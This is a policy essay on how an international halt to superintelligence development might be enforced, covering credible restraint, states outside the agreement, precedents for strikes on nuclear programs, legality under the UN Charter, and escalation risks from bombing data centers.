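If rivals might attack a state because they fear its future power, that state can try to make its promises of restraint more believable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this, assuming that it keeps developing powerful AI and may one day gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States would need to persuade other countries, before they attacked, that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival.

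Patell and Guest identify two main obstacles, both of which are versions of Fearon's commitment problem. A penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Even if today's leaders are sincere, power may change them, or their successors may be insincere.

Spending billions now to show good intentions would therefore prove very little, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked while it was still vulnerable. A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive government values dominance at 100 and loses only 20 from a ruined reputation, it still gains by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation would be enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

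Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures that the United States could start soon. It could hold regular talks with rivals and appoint officials with a record of restraint. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could gain more power over decisions to use force, including covert action. But Patell and Guest warn that new rules for secret AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

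Stronger measures would put American assets at risk. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that work only in defense, or systems that automatically shut down important American facilities after an American first strike. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and far outside current policy. A powerful state might take its chips back by force, and someone might trick an automatic system into shutting down the wrong facilities.

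Partial reassurance may still be enough, because a rival might already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten others. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of all three is then about 34 percent. In the illustration above, that makes waiting worth about 0.36, and the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last chance to 40 percent, the combined chance falls to about 20 percent, waiting is worth about 0.42, and the rival doesn't attack.

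Other proposals would make falling behind less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become more resilient and better able to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI development takes. A country that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to use force to prevent that success.

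*Demonstrating Restraint* leaves out the option of not building superintelligence, so its advice applies only indirectly to a halt. But promises should be easier to believe under a halt, because no state would yet have grown too powerful for the others to punish. The leading states would have to promise not to resume in secret, and keeping American and Chinese chips in third countries would support that promise. They would also have to promise to use their strike forces only to stop violations. That promise would be harder to support, since bombers that can reach a data center can also reach a missile base.

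## Great powers outside the agreement

The MIRI draft claims the same right to strike any country that pursues superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the halt. In practice, threatening a small country that has one imported cluster would be very different from threatening China. A country outside the halt might be a weak state, or a nuclear-armed state with few AI chips, such as Russia. It might also be the United States or China, either of which could refuse to join, or join and later leave.

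### A weak state

A small, rich country that had bought 20,000 chips before the halt would be the easiest outsider to threaten. The United States, China or a well-armed neighbor could destroy its data center in a night, and the country could do little in return. Its leaders would have good reason to believe the threat, since Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would rather persuade such a country to join. Members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters, and richer members would help poorer ones with technical advice and the cost of monitoring. A country that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban imports of its AI services. If it started a prohibited project, members would move from sanctions to force.

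The embargo would be hard to get around because few companies make AI chips and their parts. The MIRI team thinks it would be "virtually impossible" for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies.

An outsider's existing chips would gradually fail. If a tenth broke each year, about 12,000 out of 20,000 would still work after five years. But the outsider could keep looking for better training methods, and an efficiency gain of just over 11 percent a year would make up for the broken chips. The AI industry has recently managed at least a threefold gain each year. The MIRI team accepts that an outsider's research could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, though it expects this would take many years for a country with few chips.

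Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of experts moving to a country outside the agreement could speed up its research a great deal. Members would therefore make it illegal for their citizens to do, fund or teach banned research anywhere in the world, and would pay former AI developers to work on something safer.

A weak country could also host someone else's project. The MIRI team warns that a member might secretly move its research to a country that nobody monitors. A strike there could kill Chinese or American engineers, so even an attack on a weak state might start a dispute between great powers.

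### Which countries get attacked

The best statistical evidence on who gets attacked comes from nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that governments turn to force when they feel highly threatened by a particular country acquiring nuclear weapons. This is more likely when the two states have a violent history, when the target is highly autocratic, or when their foreign policy interests differ sharply.

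In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps' data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of violent history. This confirms the calculation but not the explanation. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann adds that every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic. He thinks Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

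This pattern is a problem for a halt. If the main danger is an AI that escapes human control, a superintelligence built in Canada would be as dangerous as one built in North Korea. But few governments would threaten to bomb Canada, and Canadians would not believe such a threat.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not generally deter attackers. This seems to conflict with several cases that Fuhrmann describes. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. The conflict possibly arises because the data set combines actual attacks with plans that leaders considered and dropped. It may therefore be better evidence of why leaders consider force than of why they decide against it.

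### A nuclear-armed state with few chips

Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but lags far behind the United States and China in AI. Either country could destroy a Russian data center, but Russian leaders would doubt that anyone would risk nuclear retaliation to do it. Fuhrmann's survey includes no peacetime raid on the nuclear facilities of a country that already had the bomb. The closest case was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin.

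A chip embargo is a better tool against Russia than threats of force because it does not depend on anyone being willing to risk a nuclear war, but it does depend on China's cooperation. Since 2022 Russia has bought restricted Western electronics through third countries, including China, and it could obtain AI chips the same way if Beijing allowed it. Russia would have trouble assembling a large cluster if China joined the halt and enforced the embargo, but it could buy or rent Chinese chips if China stayed out.

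Nuclear programs can survive for decades outside an agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1967 crisis. In the 1980s Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved an Indian strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. The penalties for staying out also faded. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their ban on civilian nuclear trade with India, although it still had not signed.

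The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept many other countries from building a bomb. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the halt to have at least as many members. But the treaty can survive four new nuclear powers, while they compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the halt to that of a mass nuclear exchange. Matching the treaty's membership would be enough only if the countries left out had very few chips.

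North Korea was hard to threaten even before it had tested a bomb. In 1993, inspectors found irregularities in its nuclear accounts, and it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defense secretary during the crisis that followed, later said Washington was "prepared to risk a war to stop it". But Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and the two sides settled in 1994 for a deal that froze the plutonium program. The deal later collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and other governments responded to its bomb with sanctions rather than an attack. Yudkowsky's proposed ultimatum would go to a country that now has dozens of bombs as well as the artillery.

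### A leading AI power that never joins

The MIRI plan works against Russia or a small state because the United States and China would enforce it together. If either stayed out, the coalition would lose much of its control over chips and would face an opponent that already had many of them.

China would be hard to stop with an embargo. Members could refuse to sell it Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory, but Chinese companies already design and make their own AI chips. The MIRI team describes China's progress in copying the supply chain as slow, so its existing stock of chips would matter more at first. If China has even 5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, it has about a million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are only six to seven months behind the Americans, so an embargo that took ten years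 to work would do little to stop them.

An American refusal would be worse for the halt. American companies get their chips and memory largely from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Both countries depend on the United States for their security, so they would be unlikely to join a Chinese embargo against it. China dominates the refining of the rare earth metals that electronics manufacturers need, so withholding them might be its best economic weapon. That would hurt the United States, but it would still have more AI chips than any other country.

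Only a few governments could threaten the United States or China with force, and either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If either stayed out of the agreement, the halt probably would not begin, because neither is likely to stop while the other continues. The MIRI team says countries with very large stocks of chips have to join.

### Why Washington decided not to bomb China

The United States considered attacking China in the 1960s, when China was far weaker than it is now. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations looked for ways to prevent such a test.

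Kennedy wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear program. American military chiefs had advised that China might quickly give in to air strikes if Moscow cooperated, but that the strikes would otherwise escalate. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy to ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested and said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men.

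By December the military had a plan for conventional air strikes. The plan required so many flights that the chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most thorough case against a strike. He thought an attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would have rebuilt underground behind stronger air defenses. The United States might not know about every site, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also doubted that the danger justified these risks, because a few Chinese bombs would not change the military balance in Asia.

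On September 15, 1964, the president's senior advisers decided that a Chinese nuclear test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider an attack only if fighting had already begun or if the Soviets agreed to join. The Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss a joint attack. The American election, weeks away, may also have encouraged caution.

China tested its bomb on October 16. American analysts had assumed that it would use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou. It instead used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts thought was behind schedule, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the bomb's uranium supply intact.

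Advocates of a halt can fairly answer that a superintelligence that escaped control would be intolerable for everyone, whereas the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed China. That defeats one of Robert Johnson's arguments, but his others remain, and they are stronger now because China can retaliate against American cities.

### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later, the Soviet Union openly hinted at such an attack after Soviet and Chinese troops fought in March 1969 over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. According to CNA, an American research organization, Moscow repeatedly offered talks while hinting at a nuclear strike, especially on China's nuclear facilities.

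China dismissed the early hints. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), it began to take them seriously when it learned that the Soviets were asking other governments how they would react to a nuclear first strike on China. Chinese leaders put their small nuclear force on full alert, the only time they have done so, and left Beijing. Border talks began in October.

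China gave way to a Soviet threat even though it had nuclear weapons, but the Soviets had only demanded that it negotiate. It kept its weapons, and the two sides took more than a decade to reach a final settlement. An order to abandon its most advanced AI program would be much harder for a country to accept. The Soviet threat also led China to prepare its nuclear forces for an attack, which increased the risk of accidental war.

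A threatened great power can also seek better relations with other powers. Beijing began to soften its policy toward the United States as its relations with Moscow worsened, according to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*. The Chinese historian Liu Chenshan claims that the Soviets called off an attack on China because Washington warned that it would start a third world war, as History News Network's *USSR planned nuclear attack on China in 1969, claims Chinese historian* reported. That is one historian's account, and it's uncertain how close Moscow came to attacking.

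In both crises, the government considering an attack wanted to know what the other superpower would do. A threat against China would therefore be more believable if Russia, India and Europe supported it than if the United States made it alone. Countries that feared American power more than Chinese AI would have a reason to stay neutral.

### A leading power that joins and then leaves

A great power that left the halt would be easier to watch than one that had never joined, because inspectors would know where its large clusters were. But knowing the locations would not make it safer to attack a nuclear power.

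Great powers have left arms control treaties without facing military threats for doing so. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2019 it left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits, as Scher and colleagues note.

The most credible response to an American withdrawal would be for China to restart its own AI program, since that would require only a desire not to fall behind. But restarting would end the halt instead of enforcing it.

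An American exit would also force Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to choose between the embargo and their most important ally. If China left, the embargo on new chips and chipmaking machines would probably hold, since most of the suppliers are elsewhere. The kill switches and foreign-hosted chips that Scher and colleagues list as options would be especially useful against a departing power, which, unlike a country that never joined, would have accepted them while it was a member.

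### Whether a strike on an outsider would be legal

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Members of the halt could promise not to punish each other for striking an outsider, but they could not waive the outsider's rights. The MIRI draft therefore has to rely on self-defense to justify such a strike.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorize it, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense after an armed attack. The first exception would be useless against the United States, China or Russia, because each can veto a resolution against itself.

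Lawyers disagree about how early self-defense can begin. Some read Article 51 strictly and require an attack to have started. Others also allow force against an imminent attack, and often cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later argued that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike on a training run with months to go would fail that test.

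In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the standard for striking first should be looser against terrorists and hostile states seeking weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, a UN panel of senior statesmen rejected the looser standard where the danger was distant and said that states with good evidence should take that evidence to the Security Council.

Some lawyers would let a state use force at its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack was not yet imminent. This is probably the most promising legal argument for enforcing the halt by force, because a finished superintelligence might be impossible to stop. But nobody knows when the last chance would be, so a frightened government could claim very early that it had come. The argument also assumes that someone is planning an attack, but a company that loses control of its AI may cause a disaster without attacking anyone.

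The legal case for acting against a former member would be somewhat stronger than against a state that never joined. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty normally escapes its future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise, and Article XV of the MIRI draft keeps former members subject to protective action. The former member could reply that the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, so its earlier signature could not make an illegal attack legal.

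### Whether an illegal threat still deters

A threat may be harder to believe if the government making it would have trouble justifying an attack. Fuhrmann reports that India held back from bombing Kahuta partly because officials feared that "the international community would condemn us". In 2007, President George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or a public justification.

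Even a small doubt about whether others would attack could weaken deterrence. In the earlier model, a leader who saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from superintelligence would be deterred only if he thought the chance of an attack on his project was at least 79 percent. If legal objections lowered his estimate from 85 to 75 percent, the threat would no longer deter him.

But Israel bombed the Syrian reactor a few months after Bush refused to, and few leaders condemned the strike. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps' finding that governments accept serious consequences to stop a program that frightens them enough. A government that had stopped its own AI development out of fear of extinction might use force even if its right to do so under Article 51 were disputed.

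The law would probably have more effect after a strike. If the strike was an illegal armed attack, Article 51 would give the target a right to defend itself and let its allies help. A small country with no allies could do little with that right, but China could use it to justify firing missiles at the bases the bombers came from. Other governments would also find it harder to side with the coalition.

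Broad support for a treaty could reduce this problem without settling the legal question. In 1964 Robert Johnson thought foreign opinion might accept a strike if China was openly flouting worldwide agreements on nuclear weapons. He also saw that China would probably test a bomb before anyone could negotiate such agreements. A halt would have the same timing problem. Nearly every government might support a strike on the last holdout, but a strike in the first years, when many countries had yet to join, would look more like two superpowers enforcing their own rules on everyone else.

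## How a strike on a data center could lead to war

No great power has bombed another's data center in peacetime, so nobody knows how the victim would react. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked commercial data centers during wars that had already begun.

Suppose American analysts are right about the undeclared building in western China, and 50,000 chips inside are training a banned model. After China vetoes an inspection, the United States destroys the building with conventional cruise missiles. The White House publishes the statement that the MIRI draft requires and hopes the matter will end there.

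### What else the computers were doing

Few people work in a data center at night, so a strike then might directly kill only a handful. When Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Russia's Kaluga region in October 2026, the governor reported nine people injured, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Much of the harm comes from losing the other work the computers were doing.

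On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Fortune (2026) reported that a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) noted that banking and payment services failed.

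Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that AWS's Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

Ukraine's October strikes caused similar trouble in Russia. The data center at Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that the technology company Yandex used to train its AI model, but Yandex also rented out computing there to other businesses. A dating app with 8,000 users stopped working, and its founder could not access the backup of three years' work. Some commercial courts postponed hearings because they could not open their databases, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026). Yandex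 restored most of its critical cloud services within days by moving work to other sites. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reported that rebuilding the damaged sites could take up to six months.

Backups therefore limit the damage, but patients may still die if a hospital loses access to their records for three days. How much a strike would disrupt other services also depends on the kind of violation. A secret site built only for training would have few other users. If China expelled the inspectors and began a banned run in a large declared data center, a strike might also shut down services that answer doctors' questions and process payments.

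A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips draws about 65 megawatts, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. An attacker could spare the people inside by bombing the substation that feeds the building, but that substation might also supply a town and its water pumps. Suddenly disconnecting data centers can also strain a grid. In July 2024 a fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centers switch to backup power at once, and grid operators had to reduce power plant output to match the lower demand.

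An attacker would struggle to justify the strike under the law of war. Kubo Mačák, a specialist quoted in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, says a data center is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data center where a civilian laboratory is training a model might meet neither condition, however dangerous the model is. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks the Ukrainian strikes probably broke international humanitarian law.

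Attacks can also make civilian and state computing harder to separate. Stan (2026), in *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească*, reports that after the October strikes Russia ordered owners of private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running. The order should help Russia survive the next attack, but it also gives an enemy a reason to claim that every private data center serves the state.

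### What the missiles seem to be for

Chinese officers might detect the missiles before anyone in Beijing had read the White House statement. They could not tell from radar whether a cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, and American B-52 bombers can launch both nuclear and conventional ones. In 2021 researchers found large new fields of missile silos in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Gansu and Inner Mongolia also have data center hubs that are part of China's program for moving computing inland. A missile heading for a data center could look for some time as though it were heading for the silos, even though the two are not right next to each other.

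Reaching a site that deep inside China might also require destroying radars and air defenses. Those defenses help protect China's nuclear forces, so destroying more of them to keep American pilots safe would make the strike look more like the start of a larger attack. Firing a few missiles from a submarine at one building would be less alarming but more likely to fail.

A telephone call before the strike would help reduce the risk of war. Washington could tell Beijing what it was about to hit and that it planned no other strikes, and people could leave the building. But the owner could also use the warning to send the model's weights elsewhere.

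Even without a war in progress, China might not believe the American explanation for a strike on a data center. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed a targeting error, but many Chinese people thought the attack was deliberate. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and Beijing suspended military contacts. China did not retaliate with force, but it was much weaker then, and Washington apologized and later paid compensation, which it could hardly do after a deliberate strike.

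Outsiders can also struggle to tell what an attacker is trying to achieve. UA.News, relaying Politico, described the Yandex strikes as an attempt to disrupt military planning and communications. Newsbeast's *Ουκρανικά drones χτύπησαν το μεγαλύτερο data center της Ρωσίας* (2026), relaying Reuters, reported that Ukraine seemed to be targeting Russia's AI program. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, called the Kaluga strike retaliation in kind. All three explanations could be true if a data center serves several purposes, and a frightened government would probably assume the most threatening one.

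### Choosing a reply

China could respond by restarting its other large clusters or by launching a cyberattack, which is one of the lower steps on the escalation ladder that MAIM's supporters describe. Neither would kill anyone. But the whole world would know that the United States had bombed Chinese territory, and the Chinese government might want a response its people could see.

An obvious way to retaliate would be to hit an American data center. Russia and Ukraine have already struck each other's data centers. On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack damaged one in Kyiv and disrupted the internet for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Between October 8 and 18, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex sites, one owned by the social media company VK, and one that Sberbank, Russia's largest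 bank, was still building. A pro-war Russian blogger complained that both sides had informally treated data centers as off limits until Moscow attacked one.

President Putin gave a different account, telling a business forum on October 15 that Ukraine had taken the first step. Kurir's *PUTIN NAJAVIO OSVETU UKRAJINI* pointed out that his own defense ministry had reported hitting Ukrainian data centers the month before. After a strike in western China, Washington would say the conflict began with an illegal training run and Beijing would say it began with the missiles, so each could describe its next attack as a reply.

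Retaliating in kind limits the violence somewhat, since threatening to strike a data center in return is not a threat to bomb a city. This is difficult for China because most American data centers are in the United States. China would risk far more by firing missiles at Virginia than Russia or Ukraine did by adding another kind of target to a war in its fifth year.

American companies also own data centers in other countries, and Iran has attacked some of them. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. On March 31 they named 18 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, as legitimate targets and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. The next day Iran struck AWS infrastructure in Bahrain again, according to NewsGhana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026). TechSpot's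 *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that in July Iran claimed to have destroyed the hub with cruise missiles.

The accusation had some basis, because the Pentagon has had a large cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022. But neither Bahrain nor an Emirati bank that rented space from Amazon had any part in that contract.

When a building has several uses, the country that was attacked can also decide what kind of target it has lost. On March 11 a missile destroyed a building in Tehran that Iran International called Bank Sepah's digital security center (*Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran*, 2026). The bank reportedly pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces (w.media, *Bank data center targetted in Iran*, 2026), so the attackers may have thought of the center as military. Iran called it an attack on a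 bank and threatened banks linked to the United States and Israel (Reuters, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel*, 2026). Two days later a drone hit Dubai's financial district, causing minor damage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### How quickly a limited strike can grow

India tried hard to keep a strike small in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed militants backed by Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India hit nine places it described as terrorist camps. It announced that it had avoided Pakistani military sites and called the attack measured and non-escalatory. The announcement was much like the statement the MIRI draft requires.

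Pakistan reported dead civilians, and its air force shot down Indian aircraft that night. India's director of military operations later said he had tried to explain the strike to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. Both sides then used drones, and India attacked Pakistani air defenses. By May 10 India was hitting Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages the country's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan was attacking Indian bases. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defense minister then denied that a meeting had been scheduled.

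The two countries stopped fighting that afternoon. In four days, the targets had escalated from nine alleged camps to air bases. Supporters of a halt can cite the ceasefire as evidence that countries can stop such an escalation before it goes further, but critics can reply that nobody would want to repeat those four days every time analysts found a suspicious building.

Iran retaliated far more broadly in 2026 than in 2025. In June 2025, after American bombers hit its nuclear sites, Iran gave warning before firing at an American base in Qatar. Nobody at the base died. President Trump thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire within hours. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, Iran fired at data centers, ports and cities around the Gulf.

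The difference probably had several causes, but repetition must have been one. A government can tell itself after one attack that the worst is over, but a second attack in nine months gives it reason to expect a third. In the spring, Iran's president offered to end the war in return for guarantees that the United States and Israel would not attack again. A country struck under Article XII would want the same guarantee, and the MIRI draft does not include one.

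### How other countries get involved

If the missiles came from an American bomber based in Japan, China might strike the base, which would be an attack on Japan. China and North Korea have promised since 1961 to help each other if attacked, but China's 2001 treaty with Russia requires only consultation. NATO's promise of mutual defense does not extend to Guam, another likely target, because the treaty covers only Europe, North America and the North Atlantic. Members of the halt could also cite their promise not to punish a "measured" strike.

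The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council said in November that more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones had hit its members during the Iran war, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Ebtesam Al-Ketbi, who runs a think tank in Abu Dhabi, said Iran struck the Gulf because it could not strike America directly.

Allies exposed to retaliation can also restrain an attacker. Gulf governments warned Trump that more bombing could bring Iranian attacks on their infrastructure, and he has held off, preferring to blockade Iran. Japan and South Korea would probably plead with Washington in the same way before a strike on China. But if Beijing expected them to succeed, it would have less reason to fear an American threat.

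### The nuclear threshold

None of the three largest nuclear powers has a published policy of answering a single conventional strike with a nuclear one, though the United States and Russia do not rule it out.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure, and on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems, among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear reply in extreme circumstances. The more restrictive 2022 review called deterring nuclear attack the fundamental role of the American arsenal, but kept the option of a nuclear response to a narrow range of other strategic attacks. A Chinese missile that destroyed a few computers in Texas would probably not fall within that range.

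Russia loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. Its 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack that threatened the state's existence. The new doctrine requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. It also allows nuclear use after an attack on facilities whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, or after reliable warning that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones are about to cross the border. One strike on a data center would hardly meet the first of these new conditions, but a raid big enough to get through Russian air defenses could appear to meet the last.

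China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. But the Pentagon judged in its 2024 report on the Chinese military that Beijing would probably consider responding with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack that threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system. Destroying radars on the way to a data center could therefore create a far greater risk of nuclear escalation than destroying the data center itself.

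The record since 2025 is somewhat reassuring. Ukraine damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025 and hit five of its data centers in October 2026, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to worry that the next wave would disarm it. China would have more reason to fear this from the United States. Nuclear use would more likely follow from a conventional war in which each side attacked the other's radars, satellites and command posts until one of them feared losing its ability to retaliate.

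### Getting both sides to stop

India and Pakistan stopped fighting when each could claim to have won. Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it directly, but the fighting could end without settling that dispute. A conflict that began with a strike to enforce a halt would be harder to end, because the attacker would have to know whether the forbidden work had stopped.

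An attacker may have no way to tell from outside whether a strike on a data center worked. Neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether the October attacks damaged its training equipment, according to Newsbeast. An American president who had just bombed a building in western China would want to know whether the chips had survived and whether anyone had copied the weights. If his advisers could not tell him, some would recommend bombing it again. Inspectors could find out, but a country that has just been attacked is unlikely to let them in, as Iran's behavior since 2025 has shown.

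Disagreement over the order of concessions can also prolong a war. By mid-November, Iran wanted the American blockade lifted and its frozen money released before serious talks began. Washington wanted both sides to make concessions simultaneously and to discuss the nuclear program from the start. European officials told Reuters that a deal was likely only if each side made its concessions to third parties, chiefly the Gulf states. A halt could use the same approach. China might refuse an American demand to readmit inspectors but agree to the same request from Brazil or Indonesia.

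A truce also needs an agreed list of off-limits targets. On October 11 Trump announced that Russia and Ukraine would stop attacking energy facilities. The Kremlin later said there were no specific terms, and four days after the announcement Putin threatened more strikes on power plants and data centers, according to UNN's *Putin threatened Ukraine with new strikes* (2026). Even with firm terms, somebody would have had to decide whether a data center's substation counted as an energy facility.

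### How the risk adds up

An invented example shows how the chances combine. Suppose a great power that has been struck retaliates with force 60 percent of the time. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance of a wider war, and a wider war has a 5 percent chance of nuclear use. The chance that one strike ends in nuclear use is then

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.009,

or 0.9 percent. If there are two such strikes in twenty years, and the second is no more or less dangerous than the first, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear use is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8 percent.

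| Strikes in twenty years | Chance of at least one wider war | Chance of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 55% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 86% | 8.6% |

The total nuclear risk depends as much on how often governments test the threat as on how dangerous each test is. Better hotlines and smaller missiles might halve the nuclear risk per strike, but if they also made leaders twice as willing to strike, the total would still be about 1.8 percent. The chance of a wider war, shown in the middle column, deserves at least as much attention as the nuclear risk in the last column. It is about one in three with two strikes, and a war between the United States and China could kill enormous numbers of people even without nuclear weapons.

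These figures may be too low for great powers. If retaliation were 90 percent likely and had a 50 percent chance of leading to a wider war, two strikes would bring the chance of nuclear use to about 4.4 percent. Iran's experience also suggests that a first strike makes a second more likely, since the attacker has already broken its own taboo against striking and still doesn't know what survived.

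Supporters would compare this risk of nuclear war with the danger of letting the training run finish. If the finished model had a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, and the strike had a 70 percent chance of stopping the run, the strike would reduce the risk of extinction by seven percentage points. It would raise the risk of nuclear war by 0.9 points, and a nuclear war might not kill everyone, so on these numbers the strike looks justified.

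The comparison depends on the strength of the evidence and the size of the training run. If nuclear use were as bad as extinction, a 0.9 percent risk of it would be worth taking only if the model had at least a 1.3 percent chance of causing extinction. If the government were acting on a single alarm that was 31 percent likely to be real, as in the earlier example, that threshold would rise to about 4.1 percent. A model trained with today's methods and just over the draft's training limit would be far less dangerous than that. The calculation also leaves out deaths in a conventional war.

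### If nobody tests the threat

Supporters of threats argue that if one works, nobody cheats and nobody strikes, so the number in the table's first column is zero. They usually cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for four decades without using them.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a threat can lead to strikes even when everyone obeys. In the earlier example of 200 suspect sites, an innocent site failed two separate tests about once every five years, or about four times in twenty years. If governments bombed half of the sites that failed, there would be two strikes without any violations. Not all of those sites would be in China or the United States, so the nuclear risk would be above zero but lower than the table's 1.8 percent.

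Inspecting suspected sites before any strike would greatly reduce the risk. If inspectors cleared nine of every ten innocent sites, four false alarms in twenty years would leave an average of 0.4 unresolved. Governments that bombed half of those sites would carry out 0.2 strikes on average. Even if every site belonged to a great power, the chance of nuclear use would fall to about 0.2 percent.

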